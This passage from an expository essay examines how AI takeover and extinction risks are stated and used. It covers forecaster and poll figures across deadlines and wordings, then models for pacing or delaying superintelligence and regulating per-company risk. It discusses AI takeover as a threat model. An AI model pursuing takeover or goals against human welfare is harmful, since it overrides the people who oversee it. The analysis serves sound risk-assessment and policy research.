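The risk may not have been constant, so the last column isn't the correct answer. But doubling the period added only one percentage point to the ordinary forecasters' estimates. They seem to have answered a vaguer question, such as "how shaky is Assad?", and given nearly the same figure whatever the deadline. The superforecasters did much better, which surprised Kahneman.

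This may help explain why so many reporters used "by 2030" and "within the next decade" interchangeably after Hubinger's post. Someone who hears "10%" as a measure of how dangerous AI is wouldn't see a reason to change the number when the date changes.

People are more consistent when they see several deadlines together. The tournament had 169 participants, who spent months forecasting and arguing in teams. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives their median forecasts for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 experts on AI:

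| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Changing the deadline from 2030 to 2100 raises the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 3,800. It also changes how far apart the two groups seem to be. The experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about eight times for 2100. Someone could therefore use accurate quotations to make the disagreement look either very large or much smaller.

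These forecasts date from October 2022, before ChatGPT, so they say little about the risk now.

After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that someone develops AGI by 2070. With that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% from the same people without it. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The AGI assumption surely explains some of the increase, and Hadshar treats it as the explanation, but the wording also changed in other ways. The tournament question specified that AI had to be the cause and counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The follow-up asked only for "the probability of human extinction". If the superforecasters took that literally, their 1% covers extinction from any cause, and their median for that was already 1% without the AGI assumption. Most of them probably understood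 that the question was about AI, but the comparison can't show how many did.

The experts' answers also differed with the definition of the milestone. Their median was 6% when asked to assume AI that can cheaply replace human labour, and 3% when asked to assume a year in which the world economy grew more than 15% above its previous peak. Only 23 experts answered, so this difference could be chance. The superforecasters gave 1% under both definitions.

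### "Likely", "concerned" and "afraid"

Pollsters usually ask the public for a word instead of a number, so the choice of word matters. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults about extinction from AI within 10 and within 50 years. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a poll of 3,008 registered voters that finished in early June 2026. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported two more results in September, after Hubinger's post.

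| Poll | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
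| Common Dreams, September 2026 | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

These are shares of people. The 22% means that about a fifth of Americans chose "moderately likely" or something stronger, not that Americans put the risk at 22%.

People's answers do change with the deadline when pollsters ask about more than one. In the Rethink Priorities poll, the share more than doubled between 10 and 50 years. When YouGov asked about the end of humanity from any cause, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years and 51% within a thousand. The 44% who thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity were given no deadline, and Rethink Priorities suggests that some of them may have been thinking of the very distant future. "Somewhat likely" is probably also easier to agree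 to than "moderately likely".

Being concerned about an event is different from thinking it likely. A person can be concerned about an event that she thinks has a 1% chance, or think extinction likely and rarely worry about it. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, 72% answered "a little" or "not at all". The 27% from June 2026 is the share of people who think extinction likely, while the 73% from September is the share who are concerned about a threat. Opinion may well have shifted after the warnings from Anthropic's researchers, but comparing these two figures can't show that fear of extinction nearly tripled over the summer.

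The way a poll describes AI may also affect the answers. In a Monmouth University poll in January 2023, 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll three months later. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities suspects made people imagine something hostile. Monmouth also offered fewer possible answers, so the description can't explain the whole difference.

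Some changes in wording barely affect people's answers. YouGov first asked about concern over AI in a much larger poll, right after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought that question had frightened people into worrying, so in the poll of 1,000 citizens YouGov moved it later, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI couldn't end humanity. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned.

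### A percentage of the panel

Experts can misread a carefully written question too. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of specialists and superforecasters it surveys regularly. It then reported that the average expert saw a 28% chance of the slow scenario by 2030 and a 23% chance of the rapid one, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days.

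In November 2025 an outside critic pointed out that the experts hadn't said this. Each expert had forecast what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030 as "best matching" the state of AI. That forecast differs from a probability in two ways.

The 28% includes futures in which AI never does what the slow scenario describes, because "slow" would still be the best match of the three scenarios if progress fell short of even that one.

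A share of a panel also isn't a chance, so two experts with different beliefs could both answer 23%. One is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and that most of the others will choose "moderate", so she sees no chance that "rapid" will be the most popular choice. The other thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel chooses "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody does. Like the people in Gigerenzer's rain study, readers saw a percentage and made their own assumption about what it was a percentage of.

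One forecaster on the panel, who had cited the results in an argument, realized he had misunderstood the question. The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose "rapid".

A defender of the survey thought the wording had made little difference. He argued that if the experts had found the slow scenario far too advanced for 2030, they would have given it more than 28%. The critic replied that people could have explained away a high figure just as easily, by saying that the experts had evidently seen past the wording. The critic was right that the answers alone can't show how the experts would have answered a different question. In the 2022 tournament, the institute avoided this confusion by asking each person for their own probability separately from their prediction of other people's.

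The mistake could easily spread to estimates of risk, because LEAP now uses slow and rapid progress as conditions. In May and June 2026, panel members forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
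| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Here the experts' answers did change a lot with a condition in the question. Getting a total from these figures would require weighting each one by the probability of its scenario. The 23% and 28% aren't probabilities, so they can't serve as those weights, even though they look like them.

### Seat belts and floods

Wording also affects what people do about a risk. The classic example is Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein's *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage* (1978). Most American drivers didn't wear seat belts at the time. Slovic and his colleagues suspected this was because drivers thought about one trip at a time, and the risk on one trip seemed too small to bother with. On any one trip, a person had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of a fatal accident and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disabling injury.

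Over fifty years someone might make 40,000 trips. If the trips are independent, the chance of at least one disabling injury is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 ≈ 33%,

and the same calculation gives about a 1% chance of being killed. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable towards seat belts than people who considered the risk per trip. The danger was identical, and only the period had changed. It was a small study of attitudes, though, so it can't tell us whether anyone went on to buckle up.

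Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found a similar effect with floods in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (2006). People who were told the risk of flooding over a longer period, such as thirty years, saw more danger than people who were told the risk for one year. A 1% chance of a flood each year is a 26% chance of at least one flood in thirty years. People's experience of floods also affected how they interpreted the figures. In a separate experiment, people who had looked at photographs of houses in a flooded region saw more risk than people who hadn't.

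People seemed to ignore the period in the Assad test, yet a longer period frightens them, probably because they react to the size of the number. Mellers named a period and asked forecasters for the probability, and most gave the same one regardless of the period. Slovic and Keller gave people the probability, and 33% sounds worse than 1 in 100,000 to someone who pays little attention to "per trip" or "in a lifetime".

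The choice of time period could also affect how people react to a stated risk of AI takeover. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1 in 35,000 a day. Without saying anything false, a campaigner could quote the risk per decade or per century to alarm people, or a company could quote the risk per day to calm them.

But the effect may be smaller or less predictable than with seat belts. The risk of one car trip is so low that people may treat it as zero, and stating the risk over a longer period raises it above the level they ignore. Hubinger's figure is already well above that level. Putting on a seat belt also takes little effort and protects the person who does it, whereas almost nobody can do much alone about AI takeover. And nobody has lived through an AI takeover or seen photographs of one, so people have to imagine it from films or the speaker's description.

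Converting the figure is also less reliable for AI than for driving. Records of millions of similar car trips justify using the same risk for each one, but the yearly risk from AI probably won't stay constant.

### Messages about AI

A few studies have directly tested how people react to warnings about AI. In the same poll of 1,000 citizens, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it mentioned an open letter from technology leaders about "profound risks", and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. With about 330 people per version, the poll could easily have missed a five-point effect, but it rules out a huge one.

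Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three larger experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. However, Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines rather than the size of the risk or the period it covered.

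*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after a roughly hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a short talk about his book with Yudkowsky, the physicist Greg Kestin discussed it with him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The survey used AI Impacts' question about "future AI advances" but added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention".

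Before the event, the median answer was already "40–60%", compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The added assumption should account for part of the difference, because it rules out government intervention. But the respondents had also chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did. The format may have contributed too, because Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges and the middle one was 40–60%, "roughly a coin flip", which is a natural choice for someone who has no idea.

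Afterwards the median answer was "60–80%", and the mean had risen from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed where they were. Newcomers moved the most. Nine of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject gave a higher answer, while none of the ten self-described experts did, and two of the experts gave a lower one. The whole group also became more confident.

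There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Still, an hour of argument moved the average by about six points, which is small compared with the gap between this audience and the AI researchers. Who is answering can also matter more than the wording. Kestin and Soares asked their audience whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the exact wording of a 2023 public statement. Before the talk, 93% agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 who were asked with the same wording.

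A higher estimate doesn't necessarily lead people to act. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives.

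No experiment on AI seems to have shown people the same forecast over different periods, as the experiments on seat belts and floods did. A fair version would use a forecast that already covers several dates, such as the AI models' forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, instead of converting a yearly risk into a longer one. Each group would see only one of the figures, with its date, then say how worried it was and what it wanted governments to do.

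## Which figure should a decision about building or delaying AI use?

Someone deciding whether to build or delay a powerful AI needs to know how much the choice would change the risk. An overall probability of takeover can't show that, because it averages over the options.

Suppose a government must either let companies build the first superintelligence now or make them wait two years. Jana and Karim both put the chance of AI takeover by 2050 at 20%, and both think the government is equally likely to choose either option. But they get to 20% in different ways:

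| | Takeover by 2050 if companies build now | Takeover by 2050 if they wait two years | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jana | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Karim | 18% | 22% | 20% |

Jana expects researchers to use a two-year delay to make the AI safer, while Karim expects a less careful developer abroad to take the lead during it. If takeover were the only thing at stake, Jana should want the delay and Karim should oppose it, even though both would give an interviewer the same probability of takeover.

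The overall probability of takeover is an especially odd guide for the government itself, because it depends partly on a forecast of what the government will do. Once ministers choose whether to build or delay, that choice is certain and the other option no longer affects the risk. To decide, they need the probability of takeover if they build and the probability if they delay.

A high overall figure doesn't mean that delay would help much. Someone who expects a 90% risk without a delay and 89% with one thinks delay would lower the risk by one percentage point. Someone who expects 3% without a delay and 0.5% with one thinks it would lower the risk by 2.5 points, and so has more reason to want it.

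The figures for the options must also cover the same period, and it must be long enough to include the arrival of superintelligence under each option. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 2028 without a delay and in 2033 with one, and would carry a 20% risk of immediate takeover in both cases. The risk of takeover by 2030 is then 20% without the delay and zero with it, but the risk by 2040 is 20% either way. The delay still gives everyone five more years, which may be worth a lot, but it doesn't make an eventual takeover less likely.

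### The other risks of waiting

A delay can also change risks other than takeover. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could protect them from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so waiting for it leaves them exposed to those dangers for longer. He concludes that if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, delay tends to lower the total risk, and if it is comparatively low, delay tends to raise the total.

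Whether to delay building AI depends on how fast the risk from it falls, as well as how high it is. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending humanity if someone builds it today, and other causes have a 0.1% chance of doing so in each year before it arrives. Suppose also that a superintelligence that doesn't end humanity removes those other risks. Building today then gives humanity a 90% chance of survival. If a year's delay would lower the AI risk to 9%, waiting raises the chance of survival to 0.999 × 0.91 ≈ 90.9%. If the delay would lower the AI risk only to 9.95%, the chance of survival falls slightly, to 0.999 × 0.9005 ≈ 89.96%.

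*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) examines this trade-off between a transition risk from AI and a state risk from everything else. In Binder's model, it is best to build when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion that a year of other dangers would lower it. He was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that it would be rational for selfish people who want to survive to accept even larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer. A technique that halves the danger could persuade someone to launch a system they would otherwise have held back.

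### Gan's model of pacing AI

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has published two figures of the kind needed for this decision. *How to pace the US frontier* considers the stretch of progress from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all thinking tasks. In the group's hypothetical example, this takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of irreversible takeover. The chance might fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government limited it. Progress would be slower under those limits, but both figures cover the same stretch of it.

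The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a model around these figures to find out when slowing down helps. He first turns 75% into a cumulative hazard of 1.386, since 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. The hazard in any month is

(state hazard + transition hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

State hazard depends on how capable the current model is, and people face it as long as that model exists. Transition hazard, which Gan calls "step hazard", comes with each advance to a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as ways to test models and see what happens inside them. Knowledge that researchers gain now also protects people from later models, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

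In Gan's scenario, state and transition hazard each make up half of the total hazard of 1.386. If a lab took twice as long over every step and learned nothing in the extra time, the state half would double, because each dangerous model would be around for twice as long. The transition half wouldn't change, so the total would be 2.079 and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 87.5%. Slowing down helps only if people learn enough in the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure.

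Nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan chose a value for which a year's pause at the start, with ordinary safety work continuing, would reproduce the AI Futures Project's 40%. The knowledge from that year cuts all later hazard to 35.6% of its original value, from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds only 0.018, because the first AI model isn't very dangerous. The total hazard is 0.511, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.511) = 40%. Because Gan chose the value to reproduce the 40%, the calculation doesn't confirm that figure, but we can use it to estimate the risk if safety research works less well.

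### A ceiling and a deadline

Gan considers two promises that a regulator might make. The first is a risk ceiling, which limits the hazard in every month. He sets it at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 0.016 for each. The second is a development deadline, which limits how late any level of capability may arrive, so that a foreign rival can't overtake. He allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months.

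Without any safety knowledge, the last model's state hazard alone would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If a lab used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and meeting the ceiling would take at least 17 of the 30 months. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed, no plan can meet the ceiling within 30 months.

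One plan that can keep them is to do only safety research for a year, then develop AI at the original pace. The lab's computing power quadruples during that year. Research that would have taken half of the lab's computing power then takes an eighth, and the lab can spend the rest on more safety work. This plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months, a loss Gan puts at 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is between 57% and 69% as productive as assumed, he doesn't know whether any plan would work.

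A regulator who insists on the ceiling has to accept whatever delay it requires. In Gan's simulations, a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling is delayed by a year if safety research is as productive as he assumed, by 25 months if it is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. In the last case, if the full-speed risk is still 75%, keeping to the ceiling raises the total risk to about 95%, because the smaller hazard lasts for so many more months.

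Rules that fix how labs use their computing power cause a predictable delay, but their effect on risk depends on how productive safety research is. One such rule would cut the share of computing power used to develop more capable AI from 50% to 7.7% and raise the share for safety research from 5% to 25%. It always causes a year's delay. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 16% if safety research is as productive as Gan assumed, but raises it to about 80% if safety research achieves nothing. A regulator who knows only the 75% figure can't tell whether the rule would lower or raise the risk.

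The best time to pause also depends on how safety research works. In the main scenario, it is right at the start, when waiting is safest and new knowledge can reduce the most danger. Under ordinary conditions, a pause after about month 16 does more harm than good. But if stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end, the best time to begin a year's pause is just after month nine.

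A ceiling on the monthly hazard can change the answer again. With a looser ceiling of 0.15, that pause would have to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. The knowledge from an earlier pause wouldn't keep the final models under the ceiling, and a later pause would begin after the hazard had passed it. The best date in that range lowers the total risk by only 43 percentage points, compared with 48 for the best date without a ceiling.

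Gan repeated the exercise with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The productivity needed to keep both promises stayed the same, because he lowered the ceiling in proportion to the risk. People who disagree about the full-speed risk could therefore agree on how productive safety research must be for such a plan to work, though they would aim for different ceilings.

Gan describes his numbers as judgments rather than estimates. The main scenario assumes that labs obey the rules and that the danger ends once AI beats the top experts. If the danger continues past that point, a late pause is worth more, because what people learn during it also protects them afterwards.

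### One gamble at launch

Nick Bostrom's view of when to launch a superintelligence depends on treating AI risk as a gamble that humanity takes once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

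His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if the launch succeeds and their yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people a longer life on average when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the cutoff would be 33%.

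People can wait until the risk is lower, so the 97% doesn't mean that anyone should launch at that risk. When Bostrom adds the option to wait, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. Very fast safety progress favours launching earlier because the risk soon becomes low, and so does very slow progress, because waiting achieves little. He expects researchers to learn most once they have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely.

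In this model, the main drawback of waiting is that people keep dying of ordinary causes. An average of 40 remaining years means a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the launch risk is 20%, another year's wait is worth it to someone who counts these deaths only if safety work lowers that risk by about two percentage points. For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, and who puts the other extinction risks at 0.1% a year, a fall of 0.08 points would be enough. The two could agree on every probability and still choose launch dates many years apart.

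Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. In the forum post that introduced the paper, he wrote that he had also planned to analyse the question from the point of view of reducing existential risk, but had left this for future work that might never get done. He said that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors. A commenter on LessWrong thought few readers would realize how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

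### A risk for every year of use

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much existential risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. The 2023 working-paper version has one model in which the risk builds up for as long as people use the AI, and another in which they face it once.

In the first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. If AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use, the yearly loss is 6 × 1% = 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so it is worth starting to use AI. If the chance is 2%, the loss is 12% and it is best never to start.

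If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, people should eventually stop using the AI, because a year of life becomes more valuable as they get richer. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, since the expected loss from continuing then equals the gain. The timing depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who already have a lot. If it loses value slowly, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33% total risk of extinction. If it loses value faster, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%.

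In the second model, the whole risk comes at the moment people adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| How quickly extra money loses its value | 10% growth, lifespans unchanged | 10% growth, yearly death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

A large one-time risk is much easier to justify if the benefit is longer lives rather than more money, because the risk and the benefit are then both matters of life and death. Extra money is worth less and less to people who are already rich.

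In the two models, whether a 2% risk is acceptable can depend on whether people face it once or every year. A one-time 2% risk is acceptable in five of the six cases in the table, while a 2% risk for each year of use is unacceptable in every case that Jones tried. A government that is told only that the risk is "2%" therefore lacks information it needs to decide.

Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up". He notes that his calculation treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people would be more cautious about extinction, which would lower the acceptable risk. In the 2023 paper, he leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden added it in an extension of Jones's model, and reported in August 2025 that his code for calculating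 the best pauses had an error. With the error corrected, some pause is best under certain model settings.

### Danger that begins after a successful launch

A launch can go well and still lead to disaster later. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for this, and present it as the main difference between their approach and Jones's one-off risk. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and split the risk into four probabilities:

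- p₁, that someone builds such an AI;
- p₂, that it takes over if someone does;
- p₃, that its goals conflict with human welfare if it takes over;
- p₄, that its goals start out right but it can't correct them when something changes.

In their model a takeover can be good for people, and doom requires that p₃ or p₄ goes badly:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

They use made-up scenarios to show that very different views can produce similar totals. One person puts all four probabilities at 50%, which gives a total of about 19%. Another puts p₁ at 100%, p₂ and p₃ at 30% and p₄ at 50%, which gives 19.5%. But a decision to build the AI would raise p₁ to 100%, which would double the first person's estimate to 37.5% and leave the second person's unchanged. The two people should also value safety work differently. Making sure that the AI can always correct its goals would lower the first person's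 estimate from 37.5% to 25%, a cut of a third, and the second person's from 19.5% to 9%, a cut of more than half.

The later danger could come from pollution that nobody recognized in time, or from people slowly losing any purpose in a world that AI runs. In one version of the model, the hazard rises by the same amount every time consumption doubles. Humanity's chance of surviving then approaches zero over time, and growth makes people richer but shortens the time they have to enjoy it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a cautious planner acting for everyone would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might forgo the AI altogether if the risk couldn't be brought down to zero. The conclusion about forgoing AI can change if extra consumption can improve people's lives without limit.

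A recurring risk would also change Bostrom's result. If superintelligence carried a constant 1% risk of killing everyone in each year after a successful launch, life expectancy after the launch would fall from 1,400 years to about 93, and the highest acceptable launch risk would fall from 97% to 57%. With a yearly risk of 2.5%, even a perfectly safe launch would leave people with about 39 years, fewer than the 40 they would have had without it. A government using Bostrom's argument therefore needs an estimate of the yearly risk after the launch as well as the risk of the launch itself.

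### Thorstad's argument

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), a paper about existential risk from all causes, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that reducing risk in the current period is less valuable if the risk in later periods is high. His argument challenges a common view among people who care about the far future, that existential risk is high and reducing it is therefore astronomically valuable.

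Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4. If people removed this century's risk completely, the expected number would rise to 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5, a gain of one century. If the risk were 1% in every century, removing this century's risk would raise the expected number from 99 to 100, which is also a gain of one century. When the risk is higher, people remove more of it, but the expected future they protect is shorter, and the two effects cancel out.

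A common reply is that humanity may be in a short "time of perils". The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, has suggested that people are now advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy them, but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If the danger falls to a low level once they get through this period, then surviving it gives them a very long future. The gain depends on how long the dangerous period lasts:

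| Risk per century | Expected centuries gained by removing this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 1 |
| 20% for twenty centuries, then 0.1% | 4 |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% | 28 |
| 20% for this century only, then 0.1% | 200 |

Thorstad accepts that the view he criticizes would be defensible if the dangerous period were short. But the risk would have to fall very far and quite soon, and he doesn't think the view's defenders have given good enough reasons to expect that.

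The most natural reason to expect AI risk to fall after the transition to superintelligence is that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect people from most other dangers, including badly behaved AI. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project seemed to expect the risk to be concentrated mainly in that transition. The later failures that Growiec and Prettner describe are a reason to doubt this, and so is the possibility that companies keep building new and riskier systems. Someone who expects a 20% risk this century and a similar risk in every later century can't also justify a delay by pointing to the millions of years it would save.

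The argument weakens a case for delay much less if that case rests on people alive now and their children, because one century of human life is still worth an enormous amount. The argument also doesn't apply to measures that lower the risk in every period, such as a lasting method for controlling AI. If such a method cut a permanent risk from 20% to 10% a century, the expected number of centuries would rise from four to nine.

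### Limits per reactor and limits per company

Regulators often set a limit on risk instead of comparing every option. If the limit applies to each system separately, it can obscure the total risk. For example, a common target for existing nuclear reactors is no more than one core-damaging accident per reactor in every 10,000 years of operation. If 400 reactors each just meet that target, the expected total is 400 × 1/10,000 = 0.04 such accidents a year, or one every 25 years. Assuming the reactors' risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident in any 25 years is about 63%.

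A world with many reactors can tolerate occasional core damage, because such an accident may release little radiation and operators can learn from it. Nobody would get to learn from an AI takeover, so a limit on its probability has to keep the total risk across all systems low enough that even one takeover is very unlikely.

Most AI companies' own limits don't use probabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies describe capabilities that would pose severe risks, and the companies test their models for them. A model that has one of these capabilities needs stronger safeguards. Each limit applies to what one model can do and specifies no time period. A capability is easier to test than a chance of takeover, but nobody can calculate the total risk from the fact that five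 companies each meet their own standards.

The AI Futures Project's proposal uses a unit of risk that people can add up across companies and months. The group's example is a requirement that each company incur less than a 1% existential risk per month. The group admits that this is "enormously high" compared with aviation, where the US regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight-hour. It also thinks that even 1% might be extremely hard to achieve while AI is improving so fast.

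What 1% means for everyone else depends on how many companies there are and how long they continue:

| Companies, each at 1% a month | Months | Total risk if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 42% |
| 3 | 30 | 60% |
| 6 | 18 | 66% |

The first row is close to the group's 40%. But the proposal is meant to slow AI down, and if the same progress took 30 months at the same monthly risk, the total would be 60%. The totals would be lower if the companies' systems shared flaws. If three companies could only fail together, the first row would be 17%. Gan makes a similar point about his own ceiling. Capping the hazard at 0.0492 a month for 30 months guarantees only that the total risk stays below about 77%, although the risk under his best plans is much lower. He notes that a limit on the cumulative hazard would control the total directly.

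A regulator could divide such a total among companies. A 40% risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.511. Dividing this equally among three independent companies over 30 months allows each about 0.57% a month. If three more companies joined, each company's share would fall to 0.28%, even if its systems were as safe as before. Existing companies would have a reason to object to newcomers, and newcomers could complain that the first three had taken most of the allowance.

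A single company can't be responsible for the total risk of AI takeover, because it controls its own models but not how many competitors it has or how long they all keep developing AI. The risk it adds may also be tiny even when the total is large. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which asked 166 experts in 2024, participants generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. But jointly setting a limit for each company doesn't make anyone responsible for the total risk.

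Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates and enforce a limit on that risk. Only the government could change both the limit and the number of companies working under it, so it would be responsible for the total risk from the companies it can regulate. The group suggests basing the American limit on what the US could achieve alone, then tightening it if China regulates its own companies and relaxing it if China speeds up. A company in either country could pass every test while the total risk to people in both countries increased.
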